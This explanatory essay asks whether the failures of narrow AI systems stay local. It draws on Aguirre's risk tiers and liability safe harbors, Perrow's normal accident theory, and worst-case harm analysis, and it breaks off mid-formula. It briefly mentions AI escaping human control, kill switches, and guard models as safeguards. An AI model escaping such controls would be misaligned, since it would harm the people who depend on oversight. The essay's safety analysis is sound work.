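# When the failures of narrow AI stay local: largest possible harm, coupling, authority to act and reversibility

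## Narrow AI and the question of where its failures stop

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence built for a fixed, limited range of tasks, however well it does them. Programs that play the board game Go, read chest X-rays or place bids in online auctions are narrow. Systems such as ChatGPT, which write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, are general-purpose. The distinction matters for policy because several people who want to restrict advanced AI would be less strict with narrow systems. Roman Yampolskiy, a professor at the University of Louisville, gave a common reason at a forum in Seoul in September 2026. According to Viet Nam News' *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks* (2026), he argued that a narrow system usually fails within a limited task, while a general agent can fail in many more ways.

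Narrow systems that are alike in range, skill and independence can still differ in how far their failures spread. Suppose one system plays Go better than any human, and another controls an electricity grid by opening and closing transmission lines to keep each within its limits. Each is expert at its one task, can do nothing else, and acts without waiting for human approval. A blunder by the Go program loses a game, but if the grid controller opens the wrong line, the current in that line shifts at once to other lines, and if those overload in turn, people far from the mistake lose power.

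The controller did fail within its task, since it can only switch lines and it switched the wrong one. Yampolskiy's observation holds for it but gives little comfort, because the task limited the type of mistake without limiting the damage. A system's *domain* is its task together with everything that its outputs connect to. The Go program's domain is hardly bigger than its task, and consists of a board, an opponent and a score. The controller's domain includes the power stations, the other lines, and the hospitals and water pumps that run on the current. A failure is *local* when its harm stays within the system's own site, operator or users and does not spread to other systems. A Go program's failures are almost always local, but whether the controller's are depends on facts about the grid, which can't be learned from a description of the controller alone.

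### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, has worked out in some detail how rules could favour narrow systems. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that governments should stop companies from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), and above all superintelligence, and should steer them towards controllable "Tool AI". He reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, properties that a system can have to different degrees.

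Autonomy is independence of action. Aguirre's spectrum runs from passive systems, which supply information and leave the user to act, to agents that act with little outside input or oversight. He counts autonomy as strong when a system can carry out many-step tasks, or take complex actions "that are real-world relevant", without significant human oversight, or when someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving vehicles, robots and financial trading bots meet this standard, but image classifiers and GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, do not.

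Generality is breadth, and a system is strongly general if it has a wide scope of application, performs tasks nobody deliberately trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 meets that standard. Self-driving cars do not, and neither does AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Intelligence, the remaining property, is competence at cognitive tasks, and Aguirre calls it strong when a system matches human experts at whatever it does best. AlphaFold meets this standard, but GPT-4 and Apple's voice assistant Siri do not.

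Aguirre thinks AI is most dangerous when all three properties are high. In 2025 he wrote that only human beings combined them, and that this combination makes people so effective and would allow machines to replace them wholesale. Much of his argument concerns predictability. A first-rate chess program makes moves that no person could predict, but it will not generally do anything except play chess, so only its results are uncertain. With a general system, scope and behaviour become uncertain too. GPT-4, for example, developed abilities that its trainers neither predicted nor intended. Aguirre also thinks autonomous systems tend to be less predictable than passive ones, and he sees no meaningful way for people to control a general, autonomous system that is more capable than they are.

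His examples at the harmless end are an auction bidding bot, a small language model, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated leading Go professionals. The bot is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. He describes AlphaGo as capable but narrow and very controllable.

### What the risk tiers require

Aguirre bases five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4, on the three properties. The upper tiers rely on the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The highest tier depends on computation, which he counts in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications.

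| Tier | Which systems | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Depend on risk and use; possibly a safety case that national authorities approve |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits |
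| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus requirements such as controllability and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Any model above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation | Ban until countries agree to lift the cap | The same ban |

The grid controller belongs in RT-2 because it is expert and autonomous but not general. Its developer would register it before training. Before anyone used it, the developer would have to show that the risk of major harm was below a level the authorities had set, and independent auditors would attack the system from the outside and with access to its inner workings. Authorities in every country where people could use the system would have to approve the result.

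Aguirre writes that systems with two strong properties have wider uses but carry higher risk, and that managing them will take major efforts. In his account, being a tool does not make a system inherently safe, but only means that it is not inherently unsafe, and he compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. He also wants autonomous systems to come with guarantees that limit their scope of action. Each guarantee must give a number for the probability of some event and a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures, such as the mean time between failures.

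### The safe harbor for narrow systems

Regulation of this type takes years to pass, so Aguirre proposes starting with liability, the rules that decide who pays for harm. Developers of highly general, capable and autonomous systems would face *strict* liability, meaning they would answer for harm even if nobody could prove they were careless. The liability would also be *joint and several*, so it would fall on all the parties responsible for the product, who would have to divide it among themselves. Executives and board members could be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

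A developer escapes this regime if its system qualifies for one of several safe harbors, and an injured party must then show fault, as under the ordinary rule. The safe harbors cover "weak" systems, which are roughly below human expert level at their intended tasks, "passive" systems, which can do very little without direct human involvement even after modest modification, and systems with a guarantee of safety and control. They also cover "narrow" systems. A system is narrow if it has a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks and operations, for which its developers specifically designed and trained it. Aguirre joins the conditions with "and/or", so narrowness can be enough by itself. His example is the self-driving car, which would remain under considerable existing regulation but would not face the enhanced liability.

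To claim the safe harbor for narrowness, a developer must submit a safety case to an agency or an accredited auditor. The safety case must show that the system is narrow, but not that its failures would be small. Many narrow systems would not need a safety case at all, because another safe harbor covers any model below a compute threshold set at no more than a tenth of the caps, and it requires only credible estimates of the computation. AlphaFold took about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, by Aguirre's figures, and GPT-4 itself is below that threshold. A grid controller would very probably qualify on size alone.

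Aguirre does not appear to have revised any of this in 2026. His later essay *Control Inversion* keeps the three properties but puts more weight on autonomy, warning of AI that becomes more intelligent, general "and especially autonomous" (quoted by Clark, 2025, in *Import AI 435*). The Keep The Future Human website still carries the original version of the 2025 essay, dated 5 March, and still advises against building AI that combines all three properties until people can guarantee its security. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute publicised *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, presents as the shared principles of faith groups, labour unions and organisations from both the left and the right. The declaration's principles on human control, which include demands for an off-switch on powerful systems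 and a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support, do not change Aguirre's 2025 tiers.

### What the three properties leave out

Autonomy, generality and intelligence describe a system but include little about what it is connected to. Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy partly covers this by referring to actions with real-world relevance, which separates the two systems in the opening comparison. A Go program acts only on a board, so it is strong in intelligence alone and belongs in RT-1, one tier below the grid controller. But the definition only distinguishes systems that take real-world actions from those that don't. A robot that expertly carries boxes around a warehouse also takes such actions, so it shares a tier with the controller.

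Read literally, the tiers also produce some odder placements. Aguirre lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and a range of video games without being told the rules, as strong in both generality and intelligence, which puts it in RT-2 with the grid controller, subject to the same registration and audits. A grid controller that performed worse than a human expert would drop to RT-1, and its developer could also claim the safe harbor for weak systems. Treating weakness as reassuring makes sense for the danger Aguirre mainly has in mind, a system that escapes human control, but an incompetent controller on a power grid is, if anything, more alarming than a competent one.

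Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that his tiers respond to general capability, and that some especially risky uses should attract more scrutiny. An expert AI system for virology, he writes, should probably go in a higher tier "even if narrow and passive". This is an important exception, because nothing about the system's autonomy or generality justifies it. The reason must be the subject matter and what someone could do with the answers. The legal precedent he cites for strict liability supports this reasoning. Courts and regulators apply strict liability to the transport of explosives, petrol, poisons and infectious agents because of what happens if the cargo gets out, even though something like a petrol tanker has a very narrow function.

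The scheme can reasonably be defended. It is meant to keep companies from building AGI, and Aguirre expects the rules for less acute risks to vary between jurisdictions. His RT-1 duties depend on "risk and use", and RT-2 requires a bound on major harm, so a competent regulator could treat a grid controller and a warehouse robot quite differently. But the three properties do not provide a basis for doing so, and somebody still has to work out how much harm a failure could do and how far it could spread.

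Other accounts of safe narrow systems tend to include such facts without treating them as separate conditions. Jones (2026), in a lecture at Gresham College in London, described medical imaging software as a "tamed intelligence" that people can test, verify and certify, in contrast to large language models. The software is narrow, but in Jones's description it also has measurable outcomes, gives probabilities, and works inside a larger system of human expertise and regulation. If a hospital let the software order treatment directly, it would be just as narrow, but a doctor would no longer review its output before it affected the patient. Self-driving cars show that a short task description can mislead even without such a change. Aguirre himself notes that driving is only nominally a narrow task, since doing it reliably requires extensive knowledge of the world.

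Whether a narrow system's failures stay local depends on several other factors. The first is the largest harm the system could cause through what it controls, whatever it outputs. The second is how the parts of the domain connect. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that tight connections and unforeseen interactions together make some accidents practically unavoidable. The third is the system's authority, meaning what it can make happen without a person's approval and within what limits. The fourth is how long a wrong output takes to cause serious damage, compared with how long people need to notice the fault, understand it and stop its effects. The fifth is whether the damage is reversible, meaning that people can restore the earlier state soon and at a bearable cost.

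A system can do well on all of these counts and still cause widespread harm. If its owner installs identical copies in thousands of places, one shared flaw can make them all fail together. The harm to each person may be too small to complain about but large when summed over millions of people. Or the system may be capable enough to find effects that its designers never thought of, which means they misjudged how far its domain extends.

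## Coupling and interactive complexity in Perrow's accident theory

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow tried to explain why a few small faults sometimes wreck a whole system. The book covers nuclear plants, chemical works, ships, aircraft and other technologies that can kill many people at once. His explanation rests on two properties. *Tight coupling* means that there is little slack or delay between parts, so trouble in one quickly spreads to the next. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will have a serious accident sooner or later, however hard people try to prevent it. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system works, even if they are very rare.

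### Three Mile Island

The theory grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At the plant, high-pressure water carried heat from the reactor core to a separate loop of water, which boiled and drove the turbine. *Book Review Normal Accidents*, a long summary of Perrow's book for a course at Ohio University, describes the accident. Perhaps a cup of water leaked from some seals, probably causing a false signal, and the pumps in the turbine loop stopped. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had closed the valves on the pumps' pipes two days earlier. The operators confirmed that the pumps were running, but a repair tag hung over one of the two lights that might have alerted them to the closed valves.

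Within thirteen seconds, the core heated up, the reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure, then stuck open when it should have closed once the pressure fell. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, so the operators believed it was shut.

A shutdown stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps giving off heat for days, so the core still needed water. Over 140 minutes, 32,000 gallons drained out through the open valve. Other pumps began forcing cold water into the core, but the operators cut them back because their instruments showed that a surge tank was about to fill. Standard procedure was to keep the tank from filling, because it needs a cushion of steam to absorb pressure waves that could break the pipes. The plant's designers had not imagined that pockets of steam in the system could make the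 readings misleading.

More than half the core melted. In his later encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow says that all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not noticed what the others had missed. He counts four failures: the cooling pumps, the closed valves, the relief valve and its indicator. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. A presidential commission nevertheless named inappropriate operator action as the major cause, according to the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law's 1985 review of *Normal Accidents*. Perrow replied that the operators had done what they were trained to do.

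Cases like this led him to distinguish two types of accident. In a *component failure accident*, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow in a sequence that people had anticipated. In a *system accident*, several failures interact in a way that nobody had anticipated. System accidents are a small minority. When Perrow was writing, US nuclear plants filed about 3,000 event reports a year. He estimated that a tenth of these described accidents and that 5 to 10 per cent of those were system accidents, which is 15 to 30 a year, nearly all of them minor.

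Perrow also distinguishes accidents from *incidents*, in which the damage stays within one part or one unit, such as a valve or a steam generator. This resembles the distinction between local failures and those that spread, but his boundary lies inside the plant, so a failure can spread through the whole system and still do most of its harm within the site. At Three Mile Island, the failures ruined the reactor, but the containment building held and the feared catastrophic release of radioactivity did not happen.

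### The marks of each property

Operators cannot pause a tightly coupled process. A chemical reaction, for example, runs at its own pace, and the material may not survive being cooled and reheated. The steps come in a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. There is little spare equipment, staff or supplies, and substitutes exist only where the designers provided them. In a loosely coupled system, people can store half-finished work, change the order of the steps or borrow a colleague from another department. They can often improvise when something fails, whereas a tightly coupled system relies on its designers having anticipated the failure.

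Most of the features that make a system complex are connections that cut across the main sequence of work. If one heat exchanger serves two subsystems, its failure disturbs both, and operators see two sets of symptoms mixed together. Two machines with unrelated functions may stand so close together that one explosion disables both. Feedback loops carry effects back to earlier stages, as in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one step to warm a previous one. Several controls may interact. Operators often have to infer the system's state from indirect signs. At Three Mile Island, for example, no instrument directly measured the water level in the reactor. Even the people who run some processes only partly understand them. In systems without these features, which Perrow calls *linear*, each part mainly affects the next one in the sequence, and people can see or predict the effect.

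Linear and complex systems differ in degree, since most interactions in any system are linear. *Book Review Normal Accidents* suggests that a system prone to system accidents might have 90 per cent linear interactions instead of 99. A technology's place on either scale can also change. Perrow notes that the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced, and that rules on separation and narrow routes loosened the coupling of air traffic control.

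Engineers accept complexity and tight coupling because they make systems more efficient. Using waste heat saves fuel, and a process without pauses or spare stock produces more for the same money. Perrow's example is the Canadian type of nuclear reactor, which is reportedly more forgiving than the American type but much less efficient. The American design came from naval reactors, which were smaller and safer, and power companies scaled it up to an unsafe size to save money.

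### Dams, universities and the chart

Perrow drew a chart with interactions running from linear to complex along one side and coupling from loose to tight along the other. These are some of the systems he placed in its four corners:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, aircraft, military early warning |
| Loose coupling | Post office, most manufacturing | Universities, research and development firms |

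The dam and the university show that tight coupling and interactive complexity can occur separately. When part of a dam fails, the engineers can see which component broke, but they may be unable to stop the failure from spreading to others. A university has many unexpected interactions, and even values them, but hardly anything in it is urgent. Another teacher can take an absent teacher's class, a dean can withdraw a mistaken decision, and students can learn the same material by different routes.

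An assembly line is linear because a failure in the middle won't combine unexpectedly with a failure near the end. Its coupling depends on how much stock sits between the workstations. If there is an hour's worth of parts in each gap, the other stations can keep working for an hour after a machine breaks, but without any stock the breakdown stops the whole line.

The chart also includes power grids, which have most of the marks of tight coupling. Generation has to match demand at every moment, and when a line opens, its current shifts to other lines immediately. Their complexity is harder to judge. A grid looks linear because engineers can calculate how current will divide among lines whose condition they know. But an overload can appear on a line far from the one that opened, and operators depend on instruments to detect either event.

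*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) questions whether the two properties are separate, concluding from Perrow's definitions that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity. This may often be true, since each additional tight link gives a failure another way to spread. But a dam is tightly coupled without being interactively complex. Its failure is simple, foreseeable and fully understood, and can still flood a valley. Coupling determines whether a failure spreads, while complexity determines whether anyone can predict it or make sense of it in time. An easily understood task, such as opening a dam's gates, therefore does very little to make a narrow AI system safe.

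### Why one organisation cannot have both kinds of control

Perrow thought that better management could not make a system safe if it was both tightly coupled and complex. He argued that a tightly coupled system needs central control, because things happen fast and in a fixed order, only the people at the top can see the state of the whole, and an operator who departs from the plan may upset parts of the system that he can't see. In a complex system, however, small failures combine in ways that the plan did not cover. The people closest to the equipment have the best chance of understanding what is going on, and they must be free to act on it. A system with both properties therefore needs operators who follow instructions exactly but also depart from them when the instructions are wrong. Perrow considered it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organisation to meet both needs.

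Perrow found that organisations running risky systems usually erred on the side of central control, although he conceded that quick, centralised responses had advantages too. The only solution he saw was massive redesign, which would reduce efficiency. Extra safety devices would not solve the problem, because each adds more parts and connections. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt.

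Neither property measures how much harm an accident would do, so Perrow's policy also depends on what he calls *catastrophic potential*. A university, for example, is complex but doesn't threaten anyone's life. Perrow wants society to abandon, sharply scale back or redesign systems in which an accident could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas of land. The redesign would make their interactions more linear and their coupling looser. In 1984 he listed nuclear power and nuclear weapons among the systems to abandon. His later encyclopedia entry includes milder measures, such as making companies bear the cost of their accidents, running smaller plants and building them away from cities. He also wants operators to separate things that don't need to be together. For example, there is no engineering reason to keep pools of spent nuclear fuel on top of the reactor, where a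 power failure could set them off.

### High reliability theory

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and other researchers were more hopeful. They studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, including two aircraft carriers, the US air traffic control system and the managers of a utility grid. They found that these organisations shared technical expertise, a high priority on safety, constant attention to small problems and a habit of learning from them. They also thought they had found a way around Perrow's dilemma. In normal times a carrier follows the Navy's chain of command, but in a crisis decisions pass to whoever has the relevant knowledge, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

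The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). *High reliability organizations*, an essay on the dispute, quotes his description of the optimists' view that good design and management can make an organisation more rational than the fallible individuals in it. By Perrow's account, Sagan found that their theory explained the record less well. Training was ineffective, and the organisations often failed to learn from their accidents or learned the wrong lesson. Safety lost out to production pressure and the interests of groups within the system. Sagan later argued that backup equipment and safety devices can do more harm than good.

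Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubted that Sagan's evidence settled the matter, because the same near misses could show how lucky the United States had been or how well its defences worked. They also thought the optimists had picked the wrong cases. Air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, by dividing the airspace into sectors with limited handovers between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. If anything, they say, the good safety records of such systems support Perrow.

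The sailor's authority also solves less than it seems to. Leveson and colleagues point out that junior crew on a carrier can decide only to abort, which is almost always safe because there are few other aircraft nearby. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to planes taking off from a crossing runway. So local discretion can coexist with central control where all the local person's options lead to a safe state, but someone has to design the system so that such a state exists, because the people on the spot cannot create one during the emergency.

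### Vague terms and tests at oil refineries

Leveson and colleagues object that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and that airliners rarely crash, although Perrow put both in the high-risk corner of his chart. Mining and manufacturing, which he placed lower, have killed a great many workers. Part of this criticism fails because Perrow predicts system accidents, not accidents in general, and he says himself that mines and factories mostly suffer from preventable component failures. The manufacturing plants his critics have in mind are also refineries and chemical works, and the chart lists chemical plants separately. The nuclear weapons record is a better objection, though Perrow can answer that "normal" never meant frequent. But if decades without an accidental detonation are compatible with the theory, it is hard to say what would count against it.

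Leveson and her colleagues have a stronger objection to the chart itself. Perrow gives a whole industry one position, although two plants that make the same product can have quite different designs. He placed space missions among the tightly coupled systems, but they say spacecraft designers deliberately keep the coupling loose. He also admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred the positions of some systems partly from how often they had accidents. If so, using the chart to explain those accidents would be circular. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins made a related complaint in 1999. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, quotes him on the theory's "ill-defined concepts" and its lack of criteria for measuring interactive complexity or coupling.

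Frederick Wolf tried to supply such measurements for oil refineries in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). He noted that very few people had tested the theory since 1984. According to Sammarco, Wolf modelled a refinery as a network of processing units, the pipes between them, and the points where pipes meet and workers control the flow. From this network he calculated an index of complexity, equal to the largest number of different states the refinery could be in. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous substances.

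Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied accidental releases at 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997. He treated each refinery's available resources as a factor in coupling and found a statistically significant relationship between those resources and the releases (p = 0.01). He concluded that tight coupling may come from budget decisions as well as from the chemistry. When managers cut staff and spare equipment, they remove slack, and the process becomes more tightly coupled even if its design stays the same.

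Wolf's results are the best quantitative support for the theory described here, but they support only part of it. His index applies only to refineries, as Sammarco points out. An accidental release can also come from a single corroded pipe, so a count of releases does not isolate the unexpected interactions Perrow had in mind. And a larger refinery will tend to score higher on an index built from units and pipes, while also having more places that can leak. The findings make it plausible that complexity and lack of slack raise the risk of accidents, but they do not establish that some accidents are inevitable.

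In his own experiment, Sammarco had 32 people use two versions of the software for a simulated lighting control system, one more complex than the other, with half starting on each. He measured complexity from a diagram of the dependencies between variables, using counts such as the number of independent paths through it. People found the more complex version less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. This is evidence that complexity confuses operators, which is one link in Perrow's argument, but the experiment involved no accidents and nothing was at stake.

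Perrow later narrowed the theory further. He judged that none of the best-known disasters since the book came out, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, was truly a system accident, because in all of them people made large, avoidable mistakes. Before the year 2000, many experts feared that computers unable to handle the new date would fail together. Extensive repairs prevented most of the trouble, and although some cash machines, power plants and traffic lights failed, the failures stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought, and that his theory was best suited to single, hard-wired systems such as one plant or one aircraft. Such a system can be tightly coupled inside and only loosely coupled to everything around it, in which case even a severe failure may not spread.

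### AI on Perrow's chart

Matthijs Maas applied the theory to AI policy in *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (2018). In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy cited him among others for the warning that companies racing to release products will neglect testing. They also placed AI on Perrow's chart, where they judged systems at the time to be complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few products fed one model's output into another. They expected future AI to join nuclear plants in the complex, tightly coupled corner as developers connected models to each other and to outside services.

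They were describing the systems of 2022, and the move has since begun. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) lists separate guard models and filters around a main model among the usual approaches to AI safety. Perrow distrusted this type of safety device, but whether guard models and filters make accidents more likely is an open question.

Bianchi and colleagues add two factors of their own. *Availability* means that almost anyone can obtain and run an AI model, unlike a reactor, so the possible points of failure are all over the world. *Incompleteness* means that a model has limited accuracy and may do badly on inputs unlike its training data. They ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80 per cent of the time, and answer that it depends on what happens the rest of the time.

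Their examples are less dramatic than their title suggests. Children were able to order toys through Amazon's voice assistant without their parents' knowledge because the device had access to a credit card. Facebook's translation software rendered "good morning" as "attack them", and police arrested the man who had posted it. Neither case was a system accident in Perrow's sense, because neither involved several failures interacting. But in both, the harm depended on what the software was connected to. The translation program was very narrow, and its error would have been only embarrassing if the police hadn't acted on it.

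Bianchi and colleagues adopt only part of Perrow's policy, recommending redesign and better regulation but saying that abandoning AI is not an option. Their argument treats AI as a single technology to keep or give up, whereas Perrow's policy applies to particular systems. A government could forbid a language model from operating a reactor without restricting other uses of language models.

Kroll and colleagues rely less on inevitability. They consider it a misconception that disasters are freak events arising from unforeseeable interactions, because in the cases they examined, people had known about the hazards and not acted. They still keep Perrow's point that safe components do not add up to a safe system. Leveson and her co-authors illustrate this with the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they caused a brief, normal vibration in the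 sensors. The software, as its specification required, interpreted the signal as a landing and shut off the engines. No component had failed. By the same reasoning, a high score on a safety benchmark describes only the model, so the company that deploys it still has to examine the effects of the model's outputs.

### Complexity inside a neural network

Much of the case for calling AI complex concerns the model's internal workings. Bianchi and colleagues mention that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and that nobody can easily explain its output. They contrast older translation software, whose separate stages engineers could check one by one, with a single neural network that does everything at once.

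The complexity that Perrow described in power plants arises among parts that have separate functions, can fail separately and then affect each other. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, an essay that applies his theory to aviation, treats interactive complexity as a matter of the interfaces between parts. A neural network is complex in a different way, because its parameters are not parts in this sense. None of them has a function of its own that an engineer could check, and a wrong answer does not usually mean that two of them failed. A network does share two features of Perrow's complex systems, since people understand it poorly and have to infer its internal state from indirect evidence. But a network with both features can still be harmless. A Go program may be as opaque as any network in use, but its worst move affects only the game.

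The two kinds of complexity combine when someone connects the network to other things. It then becomes one part of a larger system, and nobody can work out how the other parts will respond to it, because nobody can list in advance everything it might output. Kroll and colleagues add that drawing a large model as a single box on a diagram only makes the system look simpler, since the box hides a vast number of components, inputs and human decisions. A network's opacity thus makes interactions harder to foresee, but interactions require a connection, and people can loosen a connection without understanding the network any better. For example, Bianchi and colleagues suggest that when a language model can operate a car's brakes and steering, the driver should confirm each operation on a screen. The model would be no easier to understand, but the driver would have a chance to block its mistakes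 before they affected the car.

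## The largest harm a domain allows

The *consequence ceiling* of an AI system is the largest harm it could cause through the things it controls, whatever it outputs. The phrase is shorthand, not an established term. Perrow's "catastrophic potential", which he distinguished from coupling and complexity, is a similar idea. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) uses the term "maximum possible damage".

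Suppose a company gives a bidding bot a prepaid account with $500 in it and no means of borrowing. In a typical week the bot overpays by a few cents, and a serious bug might cost $40. The largest possible loss is $500, whether the bot works well, works badly or is controlled by a thief. This limit is different from the probability of losing the whole $500 and from the expected harm, which is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability.

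Two systems can have the same expected harm but differ greatly in the largest harm they could cause. A sorting machine that ruins $1,000 of stock every year and a floodgate controller that causes $1 billion of damage once in a million years both cost $1,000 a year on average, but only the controller could flood a town. The largest possible harm is a useful measure mainly because it doesn't require knowing how often a system fails. A neural network's failure rate is hard to work out, especially on inputs unlike its training data, but it hardly matters if the largest possible harm is small enough.

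### Imagining an adversary

To estimate the largest possible harm, Williams and Yampolskiy propose imagining that a hostile person has taken control of the AI component and is trying to do as much damage as possible. The analyst then counts injuries as well as financial losses. Real accidents seldom involve hostility, and the two found some malicious intent in only eight of the 92 incidents they reviewed from a public database of AI failures. They treat the estimate as an upper limit and expect almost every accident to do much less harm.

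The analyst repeats the exercise for each "target", meaning each thing the output affects. The list of targets in effect describes the system's domain. In a chemical plant, one output is at once a software signal, an electrical current, a valve movement, a flow rate and a change in a reaction further along. The test works only if the analyst follows the effects far enough, because someone who stops at the valve will conclude that the worst case is a broken valve.

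Williams and Yampolskiy base the need for safeguards on the largest harm a system could do. Most research AI needs few safeguards because its outputs go only to scientists. A welding robot may run on simple software, but it can injure workers badly, so factories protect them with several layers of safety equipment. Where the possible damage is high, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend human oversight and safeguards that do not use AI.

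The adversary test and Aguirre's tiers treat weak systems differently. Under Aguirre's tiers, a grid controller that performs worse than a human expert faces lighter duties than an expert one. The adversary test assigns both controllers the same largest possible harm, because they operate the same switches and the imagined adversary supplies the skill.

### Ceilings that rest on another safeguard

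Williams and Yampolskiy use a component that controls cooling in a nuclear plant to show how much an estimate of the largest possible harm can depend on which safeguards are assumed to work. One analyst might say that the plant would lose at most a day's output if the component failed, because a backup cooling system would prevent permanent damage. Another might point out that the backup could fail too, and the plant would then lose its core, though the containment building would protect everyone outside. A third might add that the containment could also fail, and a meltdown could then harm millions of people.

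The analysts are describing the same component and disagree only about which other equipment will work. The outcome at Three Mile Island was close to the second answer. Several failures combined to defeat the backup cooling and mislead the operators, and more than half the core melted, but the containment building held. Anyone who had estimated the largest possible harm as a lost day of output would have been assuming that no such combination could occur.

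Some limits do not depend on other equipment, so they hold whatever else goes wrong. A tank cannot leak more chemical than it contains, a battery cannot release more energy than it stores, and a prepaid account cannot lose more than its balance. By contrast, "the backup will prevent any damage" is a claim about probability. If the backup fails once in every thousand times the plant needs it, a ruined core becomes a thousand times rarer, but it can still happen, so the largest possible harm is the same.

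Physical limits can also mislead if the analyst measures what a system uses instead of everything it can release or commit, which may be much larger. The motor that opens a floodgate uses very little energy, but the damage comes from the reservoir water that the open gate releases. Likewise, a trading program with $500 in its account can lose far more than $500 if it has permission to borrow.

The adversary test does not say which safeguards the analyst should assume. Williams and Yampolskiy ask about the worst malfunction of the component "in isolation", which suggests that everything else keeps working, yet their own example ends in a meltdown. They treat the figure as a rough estimate of how much power the AI has over the system and the system has over its surroundings. Listing the outcome for each level of protection would be more informative: a lost day if the backup works, a lost core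 if only the containment works, and a meltdown if neither does. A reader could then see that the largest possible harm is a meltdown, and which equipment keeps an ordinary fault from causing one.

### Why there was only one Bhopal

In 1984, toxic gas from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Perrow points out in *Accidents, Normal* that hundreds of chemical plants had had the same catastrophic potential for decades, but only the Bhopal plant caused a disaster on that scale. After the disaster, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad but were not.

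Perrow explains that a catastrophe needs many conditions at once. There must be a large volume of toxic or explosive material, and either wind blowing the right way or a spark. People must live nearby in houses that let the gas in, with no warning and no knowledge of how poisonous it is, and the plant's emergency response must fall short. If any of these is missing, the accident may be quite small. In Florida, a cloud of vapour that could have destroyed a suburb drifted over it at night, when there was no traffic to ignite it. In 1974, an explosion wrecked the Flixborough chemical plant in England and part of the nearby town, but it happened on a Saturday, when few workers were in and most townspeople were out shopping. About 3,000 people died when the Vaiont dam in Italy failed without warning, but only a few died at the Grand Teton dam in the United States, where people had a few hours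 to leave.

A record without disasters therefore does not show that the largest possible harm is small. If each of the 17 American releases had had a one-in-ten chance of becoming another Bhopal, there would still have been about a one-in-six chance that none would. Expert inspection may not reveal the danger either. About 18 months after Bhopal, a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia had a similar accident, shortly after safety officials had declared it very safe. Less gas escaped, it was less toxic and few people were nearby, but hospitals still treated some 100 people. The officials then returned and called the plant an accident waiting to happen.

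If a narrow AI system has run a chemical process for five years without hurting anyone, its owner has learned something about how often it fails but very little about how much harm it could do. Perrow's argument also implies that most systems with a high ceiling on harm will never come near it. A regulator who considered only ceilings would treat hundreds of plants as if each were about to have a disaster like Bhopal. A high ceiling is a reason to look harder at how the system is connected and who can stop it, but it does not show that a disaster is likely.

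### How far one failure spreads

For a single tank, the physical limit is simply the contents. In a network, the harm depends on how many other parts fail after the first one, and engineers often study this with a *branching process*, a model that researchers also use for epidemics and family trees. Each failure causes a random number of further failures, and the average of that number is λ (lambda). One failure therefore leads to λ failures on average in the next stage, λ² in the stage after that, and so on. When λ is below 1, the average total, including the original failure, is

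1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

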